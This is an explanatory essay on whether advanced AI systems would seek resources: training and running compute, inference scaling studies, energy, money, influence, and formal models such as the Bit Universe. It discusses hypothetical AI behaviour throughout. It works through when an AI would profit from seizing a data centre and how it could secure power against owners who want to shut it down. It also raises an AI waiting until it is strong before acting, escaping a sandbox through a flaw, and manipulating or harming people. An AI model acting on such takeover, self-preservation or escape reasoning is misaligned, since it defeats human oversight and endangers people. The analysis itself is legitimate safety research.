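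This weakens step 3, because the AI could get smarter without taking anyone else's chips. Limits on hardware therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent self-improvement. The AI's owner would also find it harder to notice a better algorithm than a thousand missing chips.

But compute would still be useful to an AI that could improve its algorithms. It needs compute to test its ideas, and it may find good ones simply by trying many. A better training method also gets more out of each chip, so it could make the AI want more chips. Better algorithms and more compute are partly substitutes and partly complements, and which effect is larger would depend on whether the AI was short of ideas or hardware.

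A better training method doesn't solve the problem of passing on goals, because the AI still has to train a successor. Making the existing system run faster without changing its weights is much safer for the AI. So an AI that took Salib's warning seriously might avoid training a successor and look for ways to get more capability from its existing system.

### Once a system is superintelligent

A system can be far better than any human at planning and still have room to improve, so a superintelligence could still benefit from further training. But Bostrom's special case, in which the main benefit of improving is becoming the first superintelligence, is weaker for a system that already is the first, because training a successor can't give it that benefit again.

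Bostrom also lists reasons why a singleton, which has no serious rivals, might choose not to develop a technology. The technology might be of no use to it, take too many resources to develop, or threaten its stability. All of these reasons could apply to a smarter successor. If the pi AI already had the best possible algorithm and controlled its own power supply, it might gain very little from a smarter mind, and that mind's goals would still be a risk.

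On the other hand, a superintelligence may have worked out how to pass on its goals to the system it trains, which would make training much less risky. It might also need to keep up with a rival superintelligence. So it might still want training compute, but the case is strongest for an AI that is close to becoming superintelligent, has open-ended goals and expects competition. The claim that a superintelligent AI would acquire resources is about an AI that is already superintelligent, so the case for wanting training compute gives it less support.

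### Who acquires the compute

Today, it is developers who acquire training compute, because they want better models. Conitzer notes that several new companies, including one called Recursive, are pursuing recursive self-improvement, and that the major AI companies are also interested in it. Developers' purchases of compute show that people expect it to make AI more capable, which supports the engineering claim, but they are not evidence that AIs converge on wanting compute.

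The same goes for research that AI systems do on instruction. Conitzer's AI trained a language model because he asked it to, and OpenAI describes its research system as working under human direction. A system would support the convergence thesis only if it sought training compute because it had worked out that a more capable successor would serve one of its own goals.

Developers can also overrule an AI that doesn't want to help. Manheim concedes that developers could keep trying until they got a model that cooperated, or punish refusals in training. They could therefore build a more capable system even if Salib is right about what AIs would prefer.

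It is less clear whether an AI is acquiring resources when people buy the hardware on its advice. Conitzer considers a process in which the AI does all the research and humans only supply more hardware or approve the next step. The humans might no longer understand what is going on but continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk, and doubts the judge would ever go against the label. An AI trying to train a successor could get the compute without stealing anything if its developer approved every request for chips.

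## Hardware for running the system

An AI that decides against training a successor can still get more done by running on more hardware. If R in the numbered argument means hardware for running the AI as it is, step 2 no longer involves the risk of a successor with different goals. But the AI still has to gain enough from the hardware to justify the effort of getting it.

### What an AI can do with more hardware

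The most obvious gain from more hardware is speed. A language model writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time. This matters when an AI has a deadline, such as a chess robot playing on a clock. But extra chips can speed up a single line of reasoning only by a limited amount, because each token depends on the ones before it.

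More hardware also lets an AI search through more possibilities when solving a single problem, such as by looking further ahead in a chess game or trying more ways to prove a theorem. More time can partly replace hardware, since one server can do about as much searching in ten days as ten servers can in one day. An AI that is in no hurry therefore has less reason to acquire more servers.

With more copies of itself, an AI can divide a large job or make several attempts at the same problem. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and 22 have a 90 per cent chance. To benefit, the AI must be able to recognise the attempt that worked. Identical copies may also all make the same mistake, which would make the extra attempts much less useful.

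Copies start out with the same goals, so the pi AI could safely share its work with them. But if an AI's goal is about itself, its copies can be rivals. For example, a chess robot that wants to be world champion would compete with its copies for the title.

Copies in other places also protect an AI against accidents. Suppose a data centre has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a given year. If the AI keeps a second copy in another city, the chance of losing both is 0.01 per cent, assuming the fires are unrelated. A third copy lowers it to 0.0001 per cent. So a few backups remove nearly all of this risk, and an idle backup needs only disk space. But if one company owns all three data centres, it can switch off every copy. To protect itself from its owner, an AI would need hardware that the owner didn't control.

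### How many copies a training cluster could run

The machines that train a large model could run a huge number of copies of it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations for each of the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token in the training data, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter.

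Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. The cluster of chips that trained the model could do another 6ND operations in the same amount of time. Generating text takes 2N operations per token, so the cluster could generate 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens in that time, regardless of the model's size.

A cluster that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10^13) in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could use that model to generate 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 7 million per second. That is enough to run about 700,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each, which is faster than people normally talk.

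This calculation is idealised. It assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as they are in training, but when generating text they often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. It leaves out the computation needed to read documents and keep track of a long conversation. It also assumes that the whole cluster is available, whereas a real developer would want to use it to serve customers or train the next model. If these factors together reduced the number of copies by a factor of ten, there would still be 70,000.

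The copies share hardware. One group of chips holds the model's weights and works on many conversations at the same time. Even one copy needs enough memory for all the weights, so an AI couldn't run a single copy on one 700,000th of the cluster.

A newly trained AI could gain a great deal from hardware that already exists. It might not need to ask for that hardware, because a company that can sell the work of 700,000 copies of the AI has its own reason to run them. As with training compute, the decision to run them would reflect what the company wants rather than what the AI wants.

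### Thinking longer instead of training more

More compute while an AI is running can sometimes make up for less training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models of various sizes with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a model looks ahead through a number of possible positions, and Jones could vary that number.

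On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15 without making the player weaker. This worked until the model was looking at only a single position. A player with a tenth of the training could make up for it by using about 15 times as much compute during play, but only within limits. As each model searched more, its strength rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

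Jones was surprised that compute used at run time could so easily replace compute used in training. He thinks this is because a player in the middle of a game only has to find a good move for the current position, whereas training has to prepare it for every position it might meet.

Current language models show a similar trade-off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on difficult science questions. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. He also finds that scores eventually stop rising with more tokens, and that models with more training do better at any given number of tokens. Running compute can therefore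 replace only some of the training.

Whether training a successor saves chip time depends on how much work the AI has to do. Suppose the training would take a million hours of chip time, and the successor could answer each hard question in 1 hour instead of 15. The AI would save 14 hours per question, so it would need to answer about 71,000 questions to make up for the time used in training. If it had only a few very important questions, it would do better to think longer about them, even if it were certain that the successor would share its goals.

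### How far longer runs help

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much current AI systems gain from higher token limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran up to 12 models on seven sets of hard tasks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, often ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They found large gains in mathematics, cybersecurity and other subjects, though the gains varied a lot between sets of tasks.

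According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. But on a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

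The gains become expensive as tasks get harder. In another set of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added 3 points, for example, going from 50 to 80 per cent would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many tokens. Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so attempts with a thousand times as many would cost about $10,000. An agent that cared only about passing the test would readily spend that much, even though it's a lot for one test.

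It isn't clear at what point the gains stop. In two simulated cyberattacks, AISI saw improvements of up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. But *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that benefited less from extra tokens when training another model. On school maths problems, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder problems, extra tokens soon stopped helping.

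In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making programs run faster on graphics chips. All four kept improving, but more and more slowly. Eventually, each would have gained more by starting over several times and keeping the best result.

For one packing problem, this happened after about 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. Three sessions produced better results than either one long session or ten short ones. They beat the long session by 264 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system, which corresponds to winning about 82 per cent of games. Running the long session four or five times and keeping the best result would have improved the result by about as much. An AI can therefore sometimes do better by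 reorganising its work than by getting more hardware, which weakens step 3 for a while.

But once it has done that, it can still use more hardware for more attempts. Liu and colleagues prove that if attempts are independent and never tie, the best of n attempts beats the best of m other attempts with odds of n to m. With ten times as many attempts, the AI would get a better packing 10 times out of 11. The formula doesn't give the size of the improvement, which might be tiny. Jones noticed the same pattern in Hex, where a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games.

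Unlike the agents, human experts in seven long programming contests improved more with each doubling of the time they had spent. In the contest where Liu and colleagues compared people and agents over the same number of hours, the ten best people eventually overtook the agents. The researchers think this is because people keep learning about a problem as they work on it. A superintelligence might be even better at this, so we can infer little from the slowdown in current agents about how much it would gain from more hardware. AISI also finds that newer models get more out of extra tokens than older ones. If this continues, hardware will become more useful to AI systems as they get smarter.

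### Turning the Earth into computers

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which an AI is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The AI might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts the example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

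In this example, "resources" first means the hardware that runs the AI and later means control over the planet, which the AI wants only as material and power for its computers. Whether it would gain much from those computers depends on how it searches.

Suppose the AI checks every possible proof, starting with the shortest. If it writes each proof as a string of ones and zeros, every extra digit doubles the number of strings to check. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, enough for around 2.4 × 10^23 servers, or roughly 2^78, at 25 kilograms each. Turning the whole planet into servers would therefore let the AI check proofs only about 78 digits longer (about ten characters of ordinary computer text) than a single server could check in the same time.

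A superintelligence would surely try promising ideas first, and extra hardware might then help a great deal. But a better idea could help more than a planet full of servers. And if the AI expected to find a proof within a week on its existing machines, it would have no reason to spend years taking the Earth apart to build more.

Minsky's example is more convincing if the AI has already spent a long time looking for a proof without finding one. It can't know in advance how much computation it needs, and there may be no proof. If it cares about nothing else and nobody can stop it, a larger computer at least improves its chances. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 2, which requires the extra hardware to be worth more to the AI than what it gives up to get it.

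### Goals that need more than computation

Proving theorems, playing chess and calculating pi are unusually favourable examples for reading "resources" as hardware for running the AI, because the AI can achieve these goals almost entirely by computing. A paperclip maximiser also needs steel, and an AI that wants its candidate to win an election needs people to vote. More computing power could help either of them make better plans, but once a plan was good enough, they would need something else to carry it out.

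Time can also be the limit. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for trials. An AI that did the design work a hundred times faster would finish the whole process in just over eight years. Doing the design work a thousand times faster would save less than another week. Accurate simulations might replace some of the trials, which would make extra computing power more valuable, but the AI would need data about real patients to check their accuracy.

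According to AISI, extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. This may explain why the models soon stopped improving on the medical conversations. An AI with a goal that is hard to measure could think for a very long time without learning whether it was getting closer.

Still, nearly any long-term goal leaves some room for better planning. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use computers elsewhere to plan better uses of that region's resources. So step 1 seems plausible for running compute, at least if it means only that more would help a little. It doesn't follow that most agents would want running compute next. By Omohundro's resource balance principle, an AI that is short of steel or waiting for trial results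 would put its effort into that problem instead.

### Would a chess program want a faster computer?

Some critics reject step 4, which requires the AI to see that more hardware would help and to act on it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post by the Utrecht University research project REINS, argues that an ordinary chess program could never do this. Its programmers define its search space, the set of possibilities it can consider, which contains only chess moves and positions. Its goal has no meaning outside that space. However much computing power it has, it will never consider buying a faster processor, let alone attacking its opponent.

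This is right about ordinary chess programs, which can play far better than any human without being able to represent the computer they run on.

REINS accepts that a system with a larger search space could behave as Omohundro predicts. For example, a military drone that can already identify and kill people might kill its opponent if somebody taught it chess. But REINS dismisses this example as begging the question, because it assumes from the start that the program can consider actions outside chess.

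The convergence argument explicitly assumes agents that know, or have learned from experience, that they do better on more hardware. Arbital described this in 2016 as well beyond the machine learning systems of the time. Omohundro goes further and argues that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to model their own operation. That seems too strong for a chess program, which can't model itself if its search space contains only chess positions. It is more plausible for a system that can already reason about computers and act on them.

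Developers now build systems with much larger search spaces than a chess program's. For their software and mathematics tasks, McFadyen and colleagues gave the models a command line and let them run their own Python programs. The agents that Liu and colleagues describe can also start other agents to help them. For such a system, running another copy or using more processor time can be an ordinary action, as moving a bishop is for a chess program.

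Developers usually run such systems in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the systems can reach. A sandbox partly limits an AI's options, as the rules of chess limit a chess program's, but its limits depend on how well it is engineered. A chess program has no moves that would let it leave the game, whereas an AI with a command line might find a mistake in its sandbox that gives it options its developers never intended.

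## Control over matter, energy, money and people

An AI with a whole data centre to itself would still depend on somebody else's electricity. On the control reading, R in the numbered argument covers that electricity, along with matter, land, money, institutions and people. This makes step 6, the conflict with human interests, easier to defend, because people need most of these things too. But it makes steps 2 and 3 harder to defend, because taking over a power station takes far more effort than renting a server, and an AI can often get electricity in some easier way.

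### What computers need

The server that set the pi record used about 1.6 kilowatts on average, less than an electric kettle. The largest AI data centre now operating is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The site's computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much as some 640,000 of those servers. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling would bring the site's total to roughly 1,240 megawatts, using Epoch AI's standard allowance for Amazon. These are estimates of what the site can draw, and it may use less at any given moment.

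A site like this also needs land, buildings and workers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. OpenAI's Abilene site will cover more land than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and describes competition in AI as increasingly a contest for energy, land, water, chips and minerals.

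So an AI that kept acquiring computers would eventually need all of these, but not immediately. If it needed a thousand more servers, it could use ones that already had power and cooling. It would have a reason to want a new power station only if it couldn't get enough servers that already had both.

Building a large data centre in secret would also be difficult. Epoch AI finds and measures these sites partly by looking for their cooling equipment in satellite images, so an AI would have to weigh the risk of discovery in step 2.

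### How little energy computing could use

Better computers could delay the need for a power station for a long time, but physics sets a lower limit on the energy needed to erase information. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to a fixed state, such as 0, whatever it held before. This releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this limit in 1961.

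In 2012, ordinary computers used about a billion times this much energy per operation, so a computer at the limit could have done the work of 2012 machines drawing a gigawatt on roughly one watt. Chips have become more efficient since then, so the possible gain is now smaller.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a reversible computer avoids erasing by keeping enough information to work out every input from its output. When an ordinary adder turns 2 and 3 into 5, the inputs can't be recovered from the output, because 1 and 4 also add up to 5. A reversible adder would keep the 2 alongside the 5. In principle, such a computer can use less energy than the limit. Omohundro mentions this possibility in his 2007 Singularity Summit talk, where he expects self-improving systems to be especially interested in saving free energy.

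But saving energy this way uses other resources. The computer needs memory for everything it keeps. It also has to work slowly, because faster steps give off more heat, so it needs more hardware to do the same work per second. An AI could use less energy by using more matter, space and time, but it would still need some of each.

An AI with a fixed amount of work to do could finish it with far less energy and leave the power grid alone, but an AI calculating the digits of pi would still have a use for more energy because its work never ends.

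### Using a resource and controlling it

Needing electricity is different from needing to control it. An agent has the use of a resource if it gets the benefit, and owns it if other people and the courts recognise its claim. The resource is secure if nobody can take it from the agent against its will. The agent can deny the resource to others if it can stop them from using it.

An AI that rents a thousand servers can use them, but their owner can end the contract. If it bought the servers, perhaps through a company, the electricity supplier could still cut them off. To make them secure, it might need its own power plant and some way to defend the plant. It is also possible to deny others a resource without being able to use it, as when somebody with a bomb keeps everyone out of a data centre. Omohundro's weak system also denies a resource to others when it destroys the key to its energy store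 during an attack by a stronger system.

Most people get by with use alone. They depend on power stations every day and have never tried to own one.

These distinctions matter for step 6. An AI that denies people electricity is an obvious danger to them. An AI with a secure electricity supply is a less obvious danger, because people often enforce rules by threatening to take something away. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) lists electricity caps, compute caps and loss of internet access among the punishments that could make a superintelligence prefer trade to theft. An AI with a secure power supply could ignore the threat of an electricity cap. Even if it wanted only a reliable supply, it would have weakened people's ability to restrain everything else it did.

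### When an AI has a reason to seek control

Suppose the pi AI rents servers that compute 100 trillion digits a year, and at the end of each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner takes them back for good. On average, the AI will keep them for ten years and compute 1,000 trillion digits.

The AI could offer the owner a tenth of the server time in return for a better contract. If this halved the yearly risk of losing the servers to 5 per cent, the AI would keep them for 20 years on average and compute 1,800 trillion digits, even at the slower rate of 90 trillion a year.

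Or it could try to seize the data centre. If success would cut the risk to 1 per cent a year, it would then run for an average of 100 years and produce an average of 10,000 trillion digits. If failure would mean no more digits, trying to seize the data centre would produce more digits on average than paying as long as the chance of success was above 18 per cent. An agent with an endless task gains so much from a lasting reduction in a small annual risk that it should accept fairly poor odds of achieving it.

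The weak point in this case for seizure is the assumption that the risk of losing power after a takeover would be only 1 per cent a year. People who want their data centre back may well try harder to cut the power than a landlord with a paying tenant would. If the risk were still 10 per cent a year, the AI could expect only 1,000 trillion digits even if the takeover succeeded, and paying would be better however likely the takeover was to succeed. So control is worth seeking for security only if the AI can defend what it takes well enough to make the supply more secure.

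An AI with a short job has much less to gain. If the risk of losing its servers is 10 per cent a year, spread evenly over the year, the chance of losing them is about 1 in 20,000 during a four-hour job and more than 99 per cent over 50 years.

The best response also depends on why the AI might lose the servers. If the owner wants more money, the AI can pay. If the owner objects to something the AI is doing, it can stop. If the danger is a fire, it can keep a copy somewhere else. None of these responses helps against an owner who has decided to shut the AI down permanently. Omohundro recognises this in his 2013 chess example, where the robot has a motive to permanently stop a roboticist if it believes he will keep trying to unplug it.

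The AI could also seek security through the law. In his Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro says that such systems would find constitutional protection for property rights very important for preserving themselves. An AI that could rely on a court to protect its servers would have less reason to defend them by force. But that protection would also make it harder for people to take the servers away, even when they had good reason to.

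### Getting there first

A rival can give an AI a reason to take resources before it needs them. Whoever gets a resource first can keep others from using it, which Omohundro calls a first-mover advantage.

Suppose two AIs want the only site on a river that could power a data centre. Each has a reason to occupy the site immediately, even if it stands empty until better chips arrive, whereas an AI without a rival might wait a few years for those chips. By the resource balance principle, an agent short of chips has little use for more electricity now, but it has a reason to secure electricity that won't be available later. Long construction times also give companies a reason to secure resources early. Epoch AI found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of capacity, so a company that wants a gigawatt site in three years has to look for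 land and power now.

The first mover keeps its advantage only if it can hold on to what it claims. The advantage is greatest for resources that nobody owns yet, most of which are in space. Omohundro therefore expects agents to try to be the first to explore each region. Bostrom points out that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already secured everything within reach.

People already own most of what an AI could use on Earth, so an AI that moved early would have to take it from them while they could still fight back. The pi AI might have a 5 per cent chance of seizing a data centre this year and a 50 per cent chance after a decade of preparation. If no rival was likely to seize it first, the AI would do better to keep paying rent and wait. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it was stronger.

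### Taking resources from their owners

Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources from others. Each would give an AI a different kind of control. In a trade, the owner agrees that the AI should have the resource. A manipulated owner also agrees, but may change his mind if he discovers the manipulation. If the AI steals a resource, it can use it but has no recognised claim to it, so the resource is hard to sell and the police may try to recover it. By dominating the owner, an AI could get what he produces in future as well as what he has now. If it kills him, he can't try to get his property back, but the AI also loses any work he could have done, such as running a power station.

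In his 2008 talk, Omohundro says that an AI pursuing resources would not start out caring whom it hurt. Harm to people would matter to it only if it affected its goal, for example by provoking retaliation or depriving it of a useful worker.

Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath, and notes that laws usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. But he cites estimates that sociopaths make up about 4 per cent of the population and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, which suggests that the threat of punishment works less well on them than on other people. He recommends creating a legal system for AIs and also building them with cooperative goals.

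**People as a resource.** Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources. All living people together weigh around 500 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that needed raw material would have little reason to start with people. It might well take the farmland that feeds them, though.

People are much more useful to an AI alive. They can work, give permission, and repair machines that it can't reach. Thorstad discusses a grimmer example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused because curing cancer is supposed to reduce suffering. The answer suggests that a language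 model can recognise the unstated limits of an instruction, but it is weaker evidence that an AI with its own goal would respect them.

### Money and influence

An AI with money can buy whatever people are willing to sell. If the AI's needs keep changing, money is better than a stockpile of chips or electricity, because the AI can buy whichever one is limiting it at the time.

Influence can also replace ownership. An AI that persuades an official to approve a power line gets the electricity without owning the line or the land under it. Omohundro compares resource-seeking AIs to American corporations with a duty to maximise profit. Such companies usually buy their electricity, and they also lobby for lower prices, which is legal and often works better than theft.

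However, money and influence depend on institutions. A bank balance is an entry in a bank's records, and it buys things only while banks, courts and sellers keep working. The official's signature matters only while a government exists to act on it. An AI that overthrew the government could take the power line, but people might not maintain it.

An AI that took over could therefore lose some of the resources it had before. It might gain land, machines and energy but make its money worthless and lose the work people would have done. As Thompson points out, an AI can't steal something that people haven't made yet. An AI that needs a steady supply of new chips would have to weigh the factories it could seize against the chips those factories would stop producing.

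This gives people only partial protection. A takeover could leave the banks and factories running and replace only those who give the orders, as many military coups try to do. People would then keep their jobs but lose control of their future. An AI with robots that could mine, build and repair things would also need money and influence less, so human institutions would restrain it less than an AI that still depended on human labor.

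### Power as robustness

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that people who say an AI will seek power often mix up three notions of power. One is resource control, the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, such as money, iron, oxygen and other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a lot of it. Control over one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, even if it were useful to an AI, because it wouldn't determine what happened to humanity.

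Goal robustness means being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if things go wrong. Goal-agnostic power means being well placed to achieve many possible goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which one the agent has. Alexander Turner and colleagues define power mathematically in a similar way.

Levinstein and Rushing illustrate robustness with two people taking a bus to the airport. Only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, and this gives her more power because she can change her plan. Someone who already has everything she needs to make a sandwich can make it without such preparation.

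A chess player can't foresee the whole game in the opening, so she tries to control the centre of the board, which helps against most moves her opponent might make. Near the end, when few pieces remain, she can often work out how to deliver checkmate and no longer needs a general advantage.

Like the player in the opening, an AI with a distant goal can't foresee everything that might go wrong, so Levinstein and Rushing expect it to prepare for a wide range of events. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent that prefers a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. Otherwise, we can predict that an agent will seek robustness even if we don't know its goal.

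We can't predict that a superintelligent AI will seek control over resources, because which plans are robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A car helps you get to work on time only if you can drive. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not spend half her life getting rich. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president, even though a president controls far more resources.

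Levinstein and Rushing also consider someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter. She could become famous, pay people to follow her, write cutting posts, or conquer the world and force everyone to follow her. Conquering the world would work, but it isn't the obvious choice. We can't tell which method would suit her best without knowing a lot about her abilities and quirks.

They apply this to an AI that calculates pi. The usual prediction is that it would seize silicon production and chip factories. They suggest it might care more about an economy that can keep producing chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage. It might even fill the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to calculate pi, because these could survive rival AIs and cosmic disasters better than computers could.

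The microbes are a weak example of restraint, since a galaxy full of them would also use up a lot of matter and energy, possibly including ours. The economy is a better example, because an AI that relies on chip makers has a reason to keep them in business and no obvious need to own them. But it also has a reason to worry that they might stop supplying it. Whether it tries to control them depends on the same considerations as whether it seizes a data centre.

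Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced artificial general intelligence would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent. They give this personal estimate in a footnote and don't derive it from a calculation. It is the chance that an AI would make such an attempt, so the chance that one would succeed is lower. It also covers only AIs with goals, which they assume people will build. They think we know too little about an AI's goals and the best ways to achieve them to be nearly certain either way.

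### From robust plans to control over resources

Robustness gives an AI a reason to control resources only if controlling things people need would make its plan more robust than anything else it could do with the same effort. Levinstein and Rushing describe two situations in which an AI might have good reason to take over. It might regard people, or another AI that people could build, as a threat to its survival. Or it might need huge amounts of a raw material that people also need. In the second situation, the AI would want the material mainly because of its goal, even if nothing threatened its plan.

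They also give reasons why an AI might choose differently. It may begin with no physical presence and rely entirely on electricity and the internet, so it could need people to do physical work. It may then have a simpler option than a takeover.

Control can even make a plan less robust. Levinstein and Rushing point out that investors protect themselves by spreading their money over many assets. An AI could do the same by renting a few servers from each of twenty companies in ten countries. It would control almost nothing, but it might be harder to switch off than an AI that had seized one country's power grid and was fighting the army for it. People who need the grid would still have it, but an AI that is hard to switch off could be dangerous even if it controlled few resources.

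**What else the AI values.** An AI must also care little enough about people to go through with a takeover. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned, but this wouldn't lead it to disempower humanity. One kind of error that might lead to this is what he calls rapid swamping, in which an AI values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the loss of human control. Suppose the pi AI also cared about leaving people in charge, valuing that as much as 1,000 trillion digits. If a takeover was sure to succeed and would raise its total from 1,800 trillion digits to 10,000 trillion, its concern for people wouldn't stop it. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that nobody has shown it will be this severe.

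**How much control is within reach.** Tarsney finds that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know something about its final goals. For example, the presidency and $10 million are each better for some purposes. The prediction becomes more reliable for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve almost any goal. An AI in that position has much more reason to take control than one that would have to give up years of work for a slightly larger share of the power grid.

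## What counts as a resource in the formal models

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in ordinary prose. Several researchers have since tried to turn it into mathematics, which requires exact definitions of an agent, a goal and a resource. Their definitions are quite different, so a proof about resources in one sense may not apply to resources in another.

### A universe divided into regions

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the universe consists of a fixed number of regions, each of which is always in one of a limited number of states. At each time step, the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state.

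The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. If it assigns none, its only option may be to halt. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Returned and new resources go into the pool for use in any region at the next step.

In this model, a resource is anything that makes actions available to an agent. Both energy and technology can be resources, whereas Bostrom kept technology separate. For example, the model can let an agent turn silicon into solar panels only if it has both the silicon and the knowledge of how to do it. Similarly, an agent can't affect a distant region until it has acquired and spent whatever represents a spacecraft.

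The agent's goal assigns a score to the final state of each region, and its total score is the sum. How it values one region therefore never depends on what happens in another, and regions affect each other only through the shared pool of resources. An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. Anything it does there must then be to gain resources it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares set the model up this way because they want to know what would happen to people living in a region the agent didn't care about.

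### Three theorems

A null action is one that produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that never uses up what the agent puts in and at some point produces something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind investments such as solar panels, which take energy to make but later give it back. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that has an optimal strategy and is indifferent to some region. If the region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The proof adds the lunch to the existing strategy. Nothing gets worse elsewhere, because the agent gets back everything it put in, and the agent doesn't care what happens in the region itself. The total score stays the same, so the agent can either take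 the lunch or leave it.

Under Theorem 2, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if those resources would make possible a plan elsewhere that scores higher than anything the agent could do without them. The proof is that a strategy that takes nothing from the region can't score more elsewhere than the best plan that doesn't use the region's resources, and by assumption the agent has a better plan than that.

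Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent, measured by the difference between its scores for the best and worst states the region could be in. If taking resources from the region would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than this difference, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. The agent's total score would be higher even if this changed the region from the agent's favourite state to its least favourite.

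Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics isn't difficult and that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The proofs rely heavily on the assumption that extra resources never leave the agent worse off. If the owner of a stolen server would respond by cutting off the agent's electricity, the theft uses up resources, so it isn't a "cheap lunch" and the theorems don't apply to it.

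### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible at the end, and gives the regions different weights.

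Suppose there are two regions of four bits. Region g starts as 0000, and the agent gets one point for every 1 it contains at the end. Region h starts as 1011, and the agent gets nothing for it. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to get its energy from g. It can burn two of g's bits and use the energy to set the other two to 1, which gives XX11 (X marks a burned bit) and a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in h instead, it has enough energy to set all of g to 1 and score 4. Burning two or three of h's bits would give a score of 3, so the best strategy leaves h as XXXX.

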